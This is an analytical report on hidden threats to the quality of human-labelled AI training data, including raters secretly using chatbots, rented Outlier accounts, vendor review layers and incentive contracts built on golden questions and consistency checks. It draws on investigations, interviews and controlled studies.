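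The researchers also hired 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts each. The workers consistently agreed with the three coders less than the models did. On a task like this, a crowd worker who secretly used a good model might well have produced better labels than one who worked unaided.

The human benchmark was modest, though, because the three coders had no practice round and did not discuss hard cases. A properly trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5 helped to draft the instructions, which might have suited language models, but the results held for three studies that used their original, more detailed instructions. The tasks were to sort political texts, whereas raters often have to say which of two answers they prefer. Close agreement with three doctoral students is a less obvious goal when the question is a matter of taste.

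Crowd workers had objected to an earlier version of this argument in 2023. After researchers reported that ChatGPT labelled tweets better than Mechanical Turk workers, the workers' group Turkopticon replied in *Beware the Hype* that the study covered only one kind of task, and that clients blame workers for flaws in task design. Nakamura and colleagues' results partly support the second complaint. When they rewrote one set of vague instructions, agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

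### When a hidden machine label is still a loss

For many tasks, machine help does no harm if the buyer knows about it. Of the 120 researchers who gave Velutharambath and colleagues an opinion, about half accepted such help in some situations, such as correcting grammar or answering factual questions. Fourteen rejected it entirely, and some of them argued that there would be no reason to pay a crowd if a model's output were good enough. A lab that pays for human work and receives model output instead loses at least the difference in price.

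Chatbot labels do more harm when the goal is to learn how people's preferences vary. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, and that a chatbot always chooses the short one. Each of its labels agrees with the majority, so none looks like a mistake. But if workers secretly use the chatbot for 30% of the labels, the short answer wins 72% of the comparisons, and its lead under the Bradley–Terry formula is 0.94 points instead of 0.41. The reward model then greatly overestimates how much people care about brevity, and the 40% who wanted more detail have less influence on the chatbot being trained.

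Hidden model labels are also a problem when a lab needs an independent check on a model, such as when it tests whether an automatic grader could replace its raters. If the grader agrees with honest raters on 80% of pairs, but a third of the supposedly human labels come from the same grader, the lab will measure 87% agreement. It may then replace the raters based on a test that partly compared the model with itself. Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem by doing the human coding themselves.

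Finally, as Rilla and colleagues point out, hidden chatbot use obscures where the answers came from. A lab that orders machine labels openly can choose a strong model, write the instructions and test the results, whereas a rater in a hurry may use a weak free model and paste in half the guidelines. This matters because the equivalence Nakamura and colleagues found did not extend to every model, and two of the smaller ones did worse when the instructions became more detailed. Accurate records also let a lab remove one chatbot's labels if that chatbot later proves biased. Without those records, the lab has to either keep the biased labels or discard honest raters' work too.

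## The trade in Outlier accounts: false locations and shared logins

Even when a lab is sure that a person did a task, it can be wrong about who that person was. On Outlier, Scale AI's platform for chatbot training, some account holders appear to let strangers work under their names for a share of the pay (account renting), and other people offer accounts for sale. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, reporting fellows at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch in 2024–2025, is the most detailed report on this trade. It provides good evidence that people offer such deals, but weak evidence of how many accounts have been rented or sold.

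Outlier's *Community Guidelines* require raters to do every task themselves and prohibit them from sharing a login, opening several accounts, buying or selling an account, or misrepresenting their location or experience.

### Why pay by country creates a market

Outlier hires worldwide and bases pay on each country's customary rates, so an account from a rich country is worth more than one from a poor country. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, by the same two reporters, describes a British man whose starting rate was $15 an hour. If he had rented out his account and passed on 40% of the pay, the hidden worker would have earned $6 an hour and he would have kept $9 without working. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* reports that Kenyans who label videos for Chinese companies earn as little as $5.42 for a shift of up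 to 12 hours. Both the account owner and the hidden worker can therefore gain, while the vendor pays a British rate for work done in Kenya.

People who share an account have less to split than the advertised rate. One American on Outlier estimated that unpaid training and meetings brought the real rate below $5 an hour, so a 40% share would be less than $2 an hour.

People buy accounts to get access to work as well as to benefit from differences in pay. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) describes an underground market among Venezuelans for accounts at Appen, which then sorted accounts into four levels. New accounts received almost no work, so people bought established ones to reach the better tasks. Fortune (2025) reports that people in Facebook groups also traded driver accounts for Uber and the delivery service DoorDash, in one case for as little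 as $65.

### What the undercover reporters found

Bird and Schepers followed a Facebook advertisement to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. The group used the name of Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, but nothing suggested an official connection. The organiser, who had a Kenyan phone number, offered verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines.

The reporters joined as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number. A member called Felix, who also had a Kenyan number, wanted him to lend his identity for a new Outlier account. Felix began the registration, and Outlier asked Bartolome for a photo of his identity document. The reporters stopped there, so they never learned whether Outlier would have approved the account. But a real accomplice would have had a genuine document, and the check could have correctly confirmed the identity of a Spanish resident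 who would never do the work.

Bartolome then tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan asked $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. After Bartolome paid, Rehan demanded another $30 for a software extension, and then $50 more. Bartolome refused the last demand, having spent $100 and received nothing. The low price was suspicious because two hours of work at $35 an hour would have covered it. An owner would make much more by renting the account out than by selling it, unless he expected Outlier to block it soon.

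In a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian account owner offering hidden workers 40% of the earnings. One man from India offered him access to an Indian account for $25, though few people want those because the pay is so low. The other six people Tudor spoke to were from Kenya. One of them, Victor, said he worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him 50%, and called Tudor's offer "not bad". Jonathan, a mathematics specialist in Nairobi, said he had worked on an Italian account until its project ended.

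A third Kenyan, Mugo, offered a team for accounts in mathematics, physics and chemistry. He said Outlier kept flagging his accounts as fraudulent and had blocked 40 of them, and that he could not work out why.

Some of these claims are more credible than others. Victor showed Tudor a Canadian account, and Jonathan sent images with dates and project names. People can fake or borrow such images, but the images are still better evidence than a sales pitch. Mugo may have exaggerated the size of his business, but he was looking for work and had little to gain by admitting that he kept getting caught. If he told the truth, one coordinator had built up 40 accounts, and Outlier had found them.

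### How large the trade might be

Felix said he obtained ten working accounts a day, but he was trying to recruit Bartolome and so had a reason to make the business sound successful. Rehan's behaviour shows that people can advertise accounts they don't have. The size of the WhatsApp group is also a poor measure of the trade, because its members may include buyers, swindlers, their victims and people who are only curious.

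Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a summary of a Business Insider investigation, reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts for AI training. About 40 of them had been taken down for breaking Facebook's rules. The count suggests that the trade extends well beyond one chat, but it doesn't show how many working accounts there are.

The privacy group noyb puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000. The 1,000 people in the WhatsApp group would hold about 0.1% of the total if each controlled one Outlier account, and more than 4% if each controlled 40. Nobody outside Scale AI can tell which estimate is closer, or how many of the accounts are active.

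AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that the company had "strong safeguards in place to prevent fraud". The spokesperson said that everyone must pass an identity check before getting work, and that Outlier watches for suspicious behaviour in real time and deactivates accounts where necessary. Mugo's complaint suggests that these safeguards do catch people. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier also noticed far more bans and investigations of Facebook rings. But the company gave no figures for how many shared accounts it finds, or how much work people submit through them before they are found.

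### The closure of Remotasks in Kenya

All six of those would-be workers were Kenyan. The reporters suggest one reason is that Remotasks had employed many people in Kenya before it left the country in March 2024.

Wanga (2024), in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, quotes the email in which Remotasks told users it was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024". The company removed them from their projects and promised to pay for completed work, but gave no specific reason. The Kenya Times looked for an explanation in the platform's rules, which allow it to suspend people for false locations, shared logins, multiple accounts or poor work. Those are grounds for removing individuals, but Remotasks closed accounts across the whole country, including those of people who had followed every rule.

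Gold, summarising a report by the technology news site Rest of World, writes that workers in Nigeria and Pakistan lost access in the same month as those in Kenya, and that Remotasks blocked new registrations in countries including India, Poland, Thailand and Vietnam. A company spokesperson attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols" and the lack of notice to an administrative error. This explanation fits the internal Scale memos about removing spammers by country, but leaves the security problem unspecified.

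Workers' testimony suggests that the trouble had started months earlier. Mophat Okinyi, who had worked for Remotasks in Nairobi, interviewed other workers for *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024). The paper recounts that the digital wallet AirTM told workers in December 2023 that it was investigating their Remotasks earnings. AirTM later froze accounts over claims that the money was improperly obtained, and returned the funds to Remotasks. One woman, Ruth, lost savings meant for her newborn baby. The workers say they earned the money, and Okinyi found that they could not get an explanation. Some of the payments may have gone to people who broke the rules, but a freeze on this scale could easily have affected honest workers too.

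### Did exclusion feed the trade?

The closure plausibly pushed experienced workers into renting accounts, since they had the skills and often no comparable job, while the platforms still had work they could do. The same may have happened in Nigeria. Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, says Nigerians worked on Outlier for months despite its location restrictions, until TikTok videos about the practice drew in thousands more and the company responded with strict identity checks. The checks shut out experienced annotators along with the newcomers. This is weak support, because the article is a short opinion piece that gives no sources for its numbers.

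The evidence from Kenya is also thin, since six people who answered one advertisement cannot represent the country. Only Mugo mentioned working for Remotasks. He said he still coordinated projects there, but the reporters thought this unlikely because the company had left Kenya. The published conversations don't show when anyone began using other people's accounts. Kenya would probably have supplied hidden workers even if Remotasks had stayed, because the country has many experienced English-speaking raters and high youth unemployment. One of Okinyi's interviewees objected to lower pay for workers in some locations, and that gap gives people a reason to rent a foreign account even when they can legally open their own.

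The trade may also have helped to cause the closure, if Remotasks left because it had found widespread account fraud. The closure may then have sent more people into the trade. Scale could test this by counting the accounts it traced to hidden workers in Kenya each month before and after March 2024. It would have to adjust for any improvement in detection, because stricter checks find more fraud even if the amount hasn't changed.

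### What each check can establish

Outlier's *Working Location Policy* (2024) assigns each rater on generative AI projects a "Primary Country", which the company may verify with a government identity document. Outlier may pause an account if someone tries to work from anywhere else. To enforce this, it can draw on the records listed in its *Privacy Policy* (2023): identity documents, phone numbers, postal addresses, tax documents, network addresses and device identifiers.

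| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A person with this name and face exists | Whether that person does the tasks |
| Selfie matched to the document | The document's owner took part in the check | Who works after the check |
| Phone number | Someone with access to the number helped to register | Where that person is now |
| Tax and payment records | Who officially receives the money | Whether they pass some of it on |
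| Network address | Where the connection appears to come from | Whether that is the worker's real location |
| Device identifier | Whether two accounts have used the same machine | Whether one person or a household uses it |
| Working behaviour | Whether an account's habits suddenly change | Why they changed |

Most of these records concern the person who registers, and they can be accurate even if the account is rented. Amazon's *About Facial Data*, which explains the company's own identity checks, states that a face check is meant to determine whether a live person is present and whether the face matches the document. A successful check at sign-up does not show who will use the account later.

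Network addresses and working behaviour are more useful for that, because a vendor can keep collecting them. If an account registered in Spain appears to connect from another continent, or its owner's typing changes overnight, the vendor has reason to investigate. But these changes can be innocent, since people travel, buy new computers and work differently when they are tired. MIT Technology Review found that parents and children in Venezuela sometimes took turns on a shared computer. If each has an account, they will look like one person with several accounts. If they share one account, they are breaking today's rules for much the same reason they share the computer. Outlier also asks anyone who moves abroad for a government document from the new country, which a recent immigrant may not have yet.

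Repeated face checks are better evidence of who is working, at least at the moment of the check. Outlier now appears to use them. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announced five complaints to data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about compulsory biometric checks and extensive tracking. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports allegations that the checks recur and involve images of identity documents and video of the worker's face.

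Outlier takes screenshots about once a minute on some projects, but these help less to identify who is working, because the tool does not record the webcam. Scale responded to noyb's complaints by saying that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and keep payments accurate. Regulators have not yet ruled on the complaints. Because identity checks also intrude on honest raters, a vendor could reasonably reserve the most intrusive ones for projects where identity matters most to the data.

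### What a hidden worker costs the data

AlgorithmWatch calls it "chain lengthening" when outsourced work passes into the black market. The account owner becomes another subcontracting layer, which the lab unknowingly pays for, and a coordinator like Mugo may add one more.

The labels may still be good. Victor attributed his success to "the quality of the work submitted" and said that careless people got their accounts suspended. A Kenyan mathematician who checks a proof on an Italian account probably does it as well as an Italian mathematician would, and may be more careful, because losing the account would end unusually good pay. That incentive is weaker if a coordinator has plenty of replacement accounts, because a banned worker can switch to another one.

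The loss is much clearer when a lab is paying for local knowledge, such as whether an answer sounds natural in Italian or fits Italian law. Suppose 70% of raters in Italy would prefer a formal answer and 40% of raters in Kenya would. If people in Kenya secretly operate a fifth of the Italian accounts, the lab will find that 64% of its Italian raters prefer formality. It will underestimate the difference between the two countries, and hiring more raters through the same channel will not correct the error.

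A traded account also carries qualifications that the worker may not have. Former workers said that nobody verified degrees in Scale's expert programme for Google. Even if a vendor did verify them, the degree on a rented account could belong to the owner rather than the worker. The same applies to test results and past quality scores, so a vendor that gives difficult tasks to accounts with good records would be trusting the new worker because of the owner's performance.

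Blocking a rented account protects only future deliveries unless the vendor also tells the lab which earlier tasks came from that account. The same is true of removing a rater for using a chatbot.

### When several accounts share one opinion

Toloka, another data-labelling platform, allows each person only one account, partly to distribute work fairly. The rule also protects the data. Vendors often give the same task to several raters and take the majority's answer, which improves accuracy only if the raters make their mistakes independently.

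Suppose three independent raters each choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one person runs all three accounts and repeats the same choice on each, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because the second and third votes, which the lab also pays for, add no information.

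| | Three independent raters | One person runs two of the three accounts | One person runs all three accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 80% | 80% |
| All three accounts agree | 52% | 68% | 100% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 98.5% | 94.1% | 80% |

Two linked accounts reduce the majority's accuracy as much as three do, because they can always outvote the honest rater. Yet agreement rises as the data gets worse. When the raters are independent, only 1.5% of unanimous labels are wrong, so a lab has good reason to trust those labels most. With three linked accounts, every label is unanimous and a fifth are wrong.

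How often this happens depends on how the vendor assigns work. Suppose one person controls 40 accounts in a project, and the vendor picks three accounts at random for each task. If the project has 1,000 accounts, two or more of the three will belong to that person on about 0.5% of tasks. In a specialist project with 200 accounts, this rises to about 10%. Random assignment is therefore a good defence in a large pool, but it protects small expert projects less.

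Mugo's 40 accounts may not have worked this way, because he described a team. If each member judged the tasks alone, their errors could be nearly as independent as those of strangers. The damage would be greater if they discussed their answers or shared the solutions to golden questions. Some tasks are not put to a vote but are done by a single rater and checked by a reviewer. The danger there is that one person controls both accounts and approves their own work.

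A vendor that suspects two accounts are linked can learn more from the mistakes they share than from their overall agreement, because careful raters often agree by both being right. In the example, two independent raters are both wrong on 4% of the tasks, while two accounts run by the same person are both wrong on 20%. A badly worded instruction can also cause shared mistakes by misleading everyone, so the vendor should compare the pair with other raters on the same tasks before blocking anyone.

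## Do a vendor's review layers improve the data? Interviews and a controlled test

Some of the people a vendor puts between the lab and the rater are there to train raters and correct their mistakes. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from image labelling. Interviews and fieldwork between 2019 and 2022 describe how the layers operate, and a controlled test published in 2024 compared labels from before and after internal review. The companies in that test did far better than an open marketplace, but their reviewers' corrections explain little of the difference.

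### How a client's view reaches the worker

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people. The other, in Sofia, relied on about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East.

In Buenos Aires, a reviewer who could not answer a worker's question asked the team leader, who asked the quality analysts, who asked the client. In Sofia, the founder used English to explain a project on damaged cars, and a worker called Ali translated for colleagues who spoke little English. Ali then answered their questions on Slack, checked their drawings daily and called them into the office when their labels were inconsistent. Without someone in this role, some of the workers could not have used the client's instructions.

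Workers also learned through these layers to defer to the client. Staff at both companies described quality as doing what the client expects. When a potential client asked the Buenos Aires team to devise its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the team tried to guess which ones the client would value. This deference does little harm if the client only needs a consistent definition of a van. It would do more harm to preference data, because raters who guess what the lab wants to hear would repeat the lab's own assumptions.

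A lack of questions doesn't mean the labels are right, either. The Sofia company sorted photographed faces by age group, sex and one of seven ethnic groups, following a very short email from the client. Ali found the task easy and said nobody had asked him about it. Yet a photograph can't reliably show whether someone is 64 or 66, or which ethnic group they belong to.

Miceli and colleagues also learned that some annotation companies subcontract part of a large project when they lack staff. They argue that nobody can say who is responsible for a label when so many people are involved and there are so few records of who decided what. They did not measure error rates.

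Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed a similar chain in India in 2022, where a head office in Bangalore won contracts and passed the work to six affiliated centres in smaller cities and towns. They spent 160 hours at two of the centres. Managers, not workers, dealt with the clients. The daily reports to clients counted the tasks received, completed and pending, and the workers and hours spent on them, but did not show whether the work was correct.

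### What buyers get, and what they can't see

Buyers had practical reasons to accept this distance. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 workers in India, 10 people who managed annotation projects and 12 buyers, mostly engineers and product managers. The buyers valued annotation companies for recruiting and training workers, checking the output and managing the project. One buyer found crowd platforms cheap and good for some tasks, but paid a company extra for "much higher quality".

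The companies typically had three levels of checks. One reviewer for every four or five workers checked every label, a senior reviewer rechecked a sample, and a project manager made a final check before delivery. Participants said accuracy was usually around 98% at that point. But a misunderstanding shared by everyone in the company could pass all three checks. In one project, the client rejected the work because the workers had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guidelines did not mention.

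Some reviewers were not much more expert than the people they checked. Companies usually promoted workers to reviewer after about six months, and in one case after three. One worker's daily target rose in steps from 30 images to 65, while reviewers had a target of 250. Over an eight-hour day, the targets of 65 and 250 allow just over seven minutes to label an image and just under two to check one. Checking should be faster than labeling, but two minutes is little time for a difficult image.

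The buyers could not contact the workers directly and knew little about who they were or how the vendor had trained them. Two of the 12 buyers considered contact unnecessary, while more thought that knowing how the data was made would improve its quality. Only one buyer's company told workers how their labels had improved the model.

Removing the company does not automatically solve this. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people who bought data work through open platforms such as Mechanical Turk. These buyers often made untested assumptions about who the workers were and used improvised qualification tests to choose them.

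The studies by Miceli and Wang predate ChatGPT and mostly describe image labelling. They show how review layers can help or hinder, but not how Mercor or Scale AI manages raters today.

### Four companies against Mechanical Turk

*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether annotation companies deliver the better quality they promise. Workers outlined surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Four companies supplied 216 workers and 34 reviewers, and another 708 workers came from Mechanical Turk. Together they produced 57,648 labelled images. To compare providers, the researchers had each one label the same 234 frames four times under each of three sets of instructions.

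A software firm that handles many annotation projects mixed the tasks into its normal flow of work, so the companies were unlikely to notice the experiment and try harder than usual. The firm also saved each label before and after the annotation company's internal review. Clients normally see only the reviewed version.

About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the payment, while the companies produced none. Every company also had more than twice Mechanical Turk's share of images without severe errors (missing an instrument or marking something that was not one). The companies charged less too, with a median saving of 61% per image, including review. Each Mechanical Turk worker had completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%, so they were not an obviously careless group.

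This is the strongest evidence here that an intermediary can improve data, but it does not isolate the cause. Each company worker labelled 72 images, while each Mechanical Turk worker labelled four and had much less chance to practise. The two groups also used different software. The test compared the companies with an open marketplace, so it cannot show whether a lab that hired and trained its own raters would have done better or worse.

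Depending on the company and the instructions, 75% to 91% of the companies' images were already free of severe errors before review, so review was not the main reason for the gap.

### The labels before and after review

The study measured quality mainly by the Dice score, which compares a worker's outline with a reference outline. The score is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If each covers 1,000 pixels and they share 900, the score is 0.9. With the two more detailed sets of instructions, review left the median score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Rädsch and colleagues concluded that internal review improves quality only marginally, if at all.

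Their figures for severe errors are somewhat more favorable to the reviewers. The table shows the share of images with a severe error before and after review. The averages in the last row weight each company equally.

| Company | Short text | Longer text | Longer text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
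| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |
| Average | 19.8% → 20.3% | 19.0% → 15.5% | 12.3% → 10.5% |

With the longer text, reviewers at companies 2 and 3 removed about a third of the severe errors. The median doesn't reflect this because the typical image was already good, and a reviewer's main job is to repair the bad ones. On a second measure, which compares the edges of the outlines, company 2's median stayed at 0.99, but its 25th-percentile score rose from 0.66 to 0.92. "Marginal" fairly describes the effect of review on a typical image, but it understates how much review improved the worst images at two of the companies.

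Company 2's reviewers made things worse when they had only the short text. A simple formula shows how this can happen. If a share e of the labels is wrong, reviewers fix a share c of those and spoil a share d of the correct ones, the error rate after review is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × d

At company 2, the share of images with severe errors rose from 22% to 28%. Its reviewers must have introduced severe errors into at least 6 of every 78 good images, or about 8%, even if they fixed none of the bad ones. If they fixed a fifth of the bad ones, they introduced severe errors into about 13% of the good ones.

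The formula also suggests why each added layer of review helps less than the last. Each new reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct labels to spoil. When 5% of labels are wrong, a reviewer who fixes 40% of the errors but spoils about 2% of the correct labels leaves the error rate unchanged.

More corrections by reviewers do not necessarily lead to better data. Company 1's reviewers changed about one image in three and company 4's only one in ten, yet company 4 delivered better outlines with both of the more detailed sets of instructions. A lab that judges vendors by how many corrections their reviewers make could therefore reward a vendor that delivers worse data.

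### Better instructions did more

The short instructions had 168 words on seven slides. The longer text had 446 words, with examples and counterexamples, and the illustrated version had 961 words and pictures of rare cases. Before review, the average rate of severe errors was about 20% with the short text and 12% with the illustrated version. Workers given the illustrated version without review did much better than those given the short text with review.

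Longer text alone helped less reliably, with fewer severe errors at companies 2 and 4 but more at companies 1 and 3. Each worker saw only one version, so individual practice alone does not explain the improvement. However, the companies always received the shortest version first, and teams may have carried some of what they learned into later rounds.

The test probably underestimates how much reviewers improve the data in ordinary projects. To treat the companies equally, the researchers refused to answer questions about the content of the instructions, so reviewers could not pass difficult cases up to the client as they could in Buenos Aires. The workers also knew that someone would check their work, so the "before" labels already include any extra care this prompted. If a company dismissed its reviewers, first attempts might get worse.

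Review was more likely to improve images in which an instrument was too dark, partly hidden or overlapping another. A vendor could therefore send these images to its best reviewers instead of giving every image the same brief check.

### From surgical instruments to chatbot answers

Judgments of chatbot answers take more work to check than image markings. A reviewer can see at once that an outline misses the edge of a surgical instrument, but to check a preference label properly, they must read both answers and repeat most of the rater's work. Reviewers of chatbot feedback may also have to look for signs that the rater used AI.

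When a rater chooses an answer that gives a dangerous drug dose, a reviewer with medical knowledge can correct the label, much as an image reviewer corrects an outline. But if the choice is a matter of taste, the reviewer only replaces one opinion with another. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers, and that a reviewer who shares this view overturns half of the labels that favor the longer one. The shorter answer's share rises to 80%, and its lead under the Bradley–Terry formula rises from 0.41 to 1.39 points. The vendor can present the apparent increase in agreement as an improvement, but the lab has a less accurate picture of what people want.

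The finding about instructions is more likely to carry over. A rater cannot work out alone whether the lab prefers a cautious answer to a complete one. Rewriting one set of vague instructions also greatly increased agreement in Nakamura and colleagues' study of political texts.

### A vendor and hired experts in 47 languages

A Meta project, *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to chatbot feedback. Raters judged how well chatbot answers in 47 language varieties matched what a native speaker would write. They compared two answers to each of 6,423 prompts and scored both from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency or local accuracy.

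An outside vendor supplied raters for all 47 varieties, and the researchers separately hired one expert for each of 43 of them. The vendor checked its raters' identity, location and language skills and prepared a video, clarifications and quizzes. The researchers trained the experts in live sessions. Both groups had to score at least 80% on practice tests.

The experts could ask the project team questions in two or three live sessions a week, while the vendor's raters had one. Both groups could record difficult cases in a shared log. The experts rated a subset of the same answers, and the team compared the vendor's labels with the experts' to find systematic errors and misreadings of the guidelines. This check is more independent than a review by the vendor's own staff, who may share the raters' misunderstanding. But with one expert per language, a disagreement may reflect that expert's taste.

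Overall agreement among raters was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. The account of the rating process does not separately report how closely the vendor's raters matched the experts, so we cannot tell whether the group with less contact made more mistakes. Any such difference would be hard to interpret because the groups were also selected and trained differently.

The pilot is more informative about where disagreement begins. It covered five languages that the researchers spoke, and even they, working from the guidelines without a vendor, struggled at first to agree on how to rate answers for local tone. They then revised the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete and built a new rating tool. The share of local-tone rating pairs no more than one point apart rose from 75% to 84% across the five languages, although it fell in Italian.

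That measure is lenient, because two people choosing scores from 1 to 5 at random would meet it 52% of the time. The team also changed several things at once, so the guidelines alone cannot be credited. Still, the episode suggests that a lab should check whether its own staff can agree on a task before blaming a vendor's raters for disagreeing.

### The missing study of layers

None of these studies relates the number of layers to the number of wrong labels. *Quality Assured* comes closest, but it compares companies with a marketplace and measures review inside each company. It does not test what happens when a company subcontracts the work.

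A direct test would send the same set of preference pairs through three routes: raters the lab hires itself, raters from one vendor, and raters from vendors that subcontract the work. The lab would assign the pairs to the routes at random and give all raters the same guidelines. Specialists would then judge a sample of the labels, with no deadline and without knowing which route each label came from. For questions of taste, where there is no right answer, the lab could compare the spread of the raters' opinions with that of a separate panel.

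The lab would have to decide whether to hold constant its spending per label or the raters' pay, and either version would be useful. If it spends the same amount per label on every route, raters on the longest chain will probably earn the least, and the result will show the full effect of subcontracting as labs experience it. If every rater earns the same, any remaining difference must come from something other than pay, such as lost instructions or weaker checks. The lab should also save the labels before and after each review, and record how many questions raters asked and how long they waited for an answer.

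Such a study need not be very large. If every error were independent, each route would need about 2,400 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 15% and 18% at the usual 5% significance level. But a careless rater makes many related errors. If each rater labelled 50 pairs and the correlation between one rater's errors were 0.05, each route would need about 8,300 labels from 165 raters.

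At Lambert's prices of one to ten dollars a label, the labels for all three routes would cost about $25,000 to $250,000, excluding the specialists' fees. That is less than the price of a small contract for preference data. Including enough vendors on each route would be harder, but with only one vendor per route, the effect of a bad manager could be mistaken for the effect of an extra layer.

Some buyers may already have some of the data needed to answer this question. According to Miceli and colleagues, large companies sometimes give the same dataset to several annotation companies and compare the results. If those buyers also asked each company which tasks it had subcontracted, they could begin to compare error rates with and without subcontracting.

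## Hidden test questions and pay: two 2025 studies of how to keep raters careful

Reviewers can fix some careless labels, but a lab would prefer raters to take care in the first place. Getting them to do so is what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work whose quality depends on effort the principal cannot see. A buyer of preference labels sees only which answer the rater clicked, so it needs a visible signal of effort and a way to tie pay to that signal.

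Two 2025 papers apply this theory to preference labels. Their teams overlap, and one member works at Meta. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) compares ways to measure how careful a rater is and simple ways to reward that care. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues) studies bonuses that depend on hidden test questions. Both are mostly mathematical, and only the second includes an experiment with paid raters.

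### A rater who chooses how careful to be

In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, the rater picks a quality level, η (eta), between 0 and 1, which is the share of pairs they read carefully. On those pairs, the rater chooses as a careful person drawn at random from the public would. On the rest, they pick either response with equal probability. Raising η takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last.

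The company first sets the pay rule. The rater then chooses the η that best balances expected pay against effort, or turns the job down if no choice makes it worthwhile. If the company could observe η, it would specify η in the contract. Because it can't, it gets worse data, pays more in wages, or both, and the model measures that loss against the ideal case.

The company also can't identify careless raters from the quality of the finished chatbot, because training combines each rater's labels with those of many others and often with machine-made data. It has to inspect the labels directly.

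### Checking against an expert, or against the rater's own answers

The usual check is to have an expert label a sample of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. This works well when one answer is plainly better. When people reasonably disagree, a careful rater will often differ from a careful expert. If a share p of the public prefers answer A, and the expert picks A with probability q, the chance that rater and expert agree is:

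½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

Suppose opinion on each pair splits 60–40 and the expert's choice follows the same odds. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin for every pair.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring instead. The company slips some pairs into the rater's work twice and checks whether the two labels match. The chance of a match is ½ + ½η(1 − δ), where δ (delta) allows for careful people who change their minds. The formula doesn't depend on how the public splits on a pair, because the rater's labels are compared only with each other.

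The table applies both formulas to a careful rater and to one who guesses on 30% of pairs, with δ set at 0.1. The last column roughly estimates how many checks a company needs to catch 80% of these guessers while wrongly failing about 5% of careful raters.

| What the company compares the label with | Careful rater agrees | Rater who guesses on 30% agrees | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label, opinion split 60–40 | 52% | 51.4% | about 43,000 |
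| Expert's label, opinion split 90–10 | 82% | 72.4% | about 110 |
| Rater's own earlier label | 95% | 81.5% | about 30 |

Real datasets mix clear and doubtful pairs. For three of the four datasets the paper examines, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to make the errors tolerably rare, even with the best possible test. The fourth, where most preferences were clear, needed far fewer. For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check could mean inspecting several hundred. According to the paper, a company that can afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

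The case for self-consistency depends heavily on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier label every time. So will one who remembers the pair, and probably one who pastes it into the same chatbot twice. Self-consistency therefore catches random slips but misses much of the systematic error. An expert or a golden question can catch the rater who favours length, as long as the shorter answer is better in some of the test pairs.

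### What simple contracts achieve

Once the company has a signal, it can base pay on it in two simple ways. A bonus contract pays a base wage plus a fixed bonus if enough of the checked labels pass. A linear contract raises pay in proportion to the share that pass. Under either contract, bad luck can cost a careful rater money. Most people dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it.

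More checks reduce the role of luck. With n checked labels, Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the company's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus contract and 1/n under the best linear one. No contract can beat the 1/n rate. At these rates, raising n from 100 to 400 cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.3 under the bonus contract and four under the linear one. The rates apply to large n, so they don't show which contract is better for a company with 20 checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues also see an advantage in a bonus, because a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the quality that raters choose.

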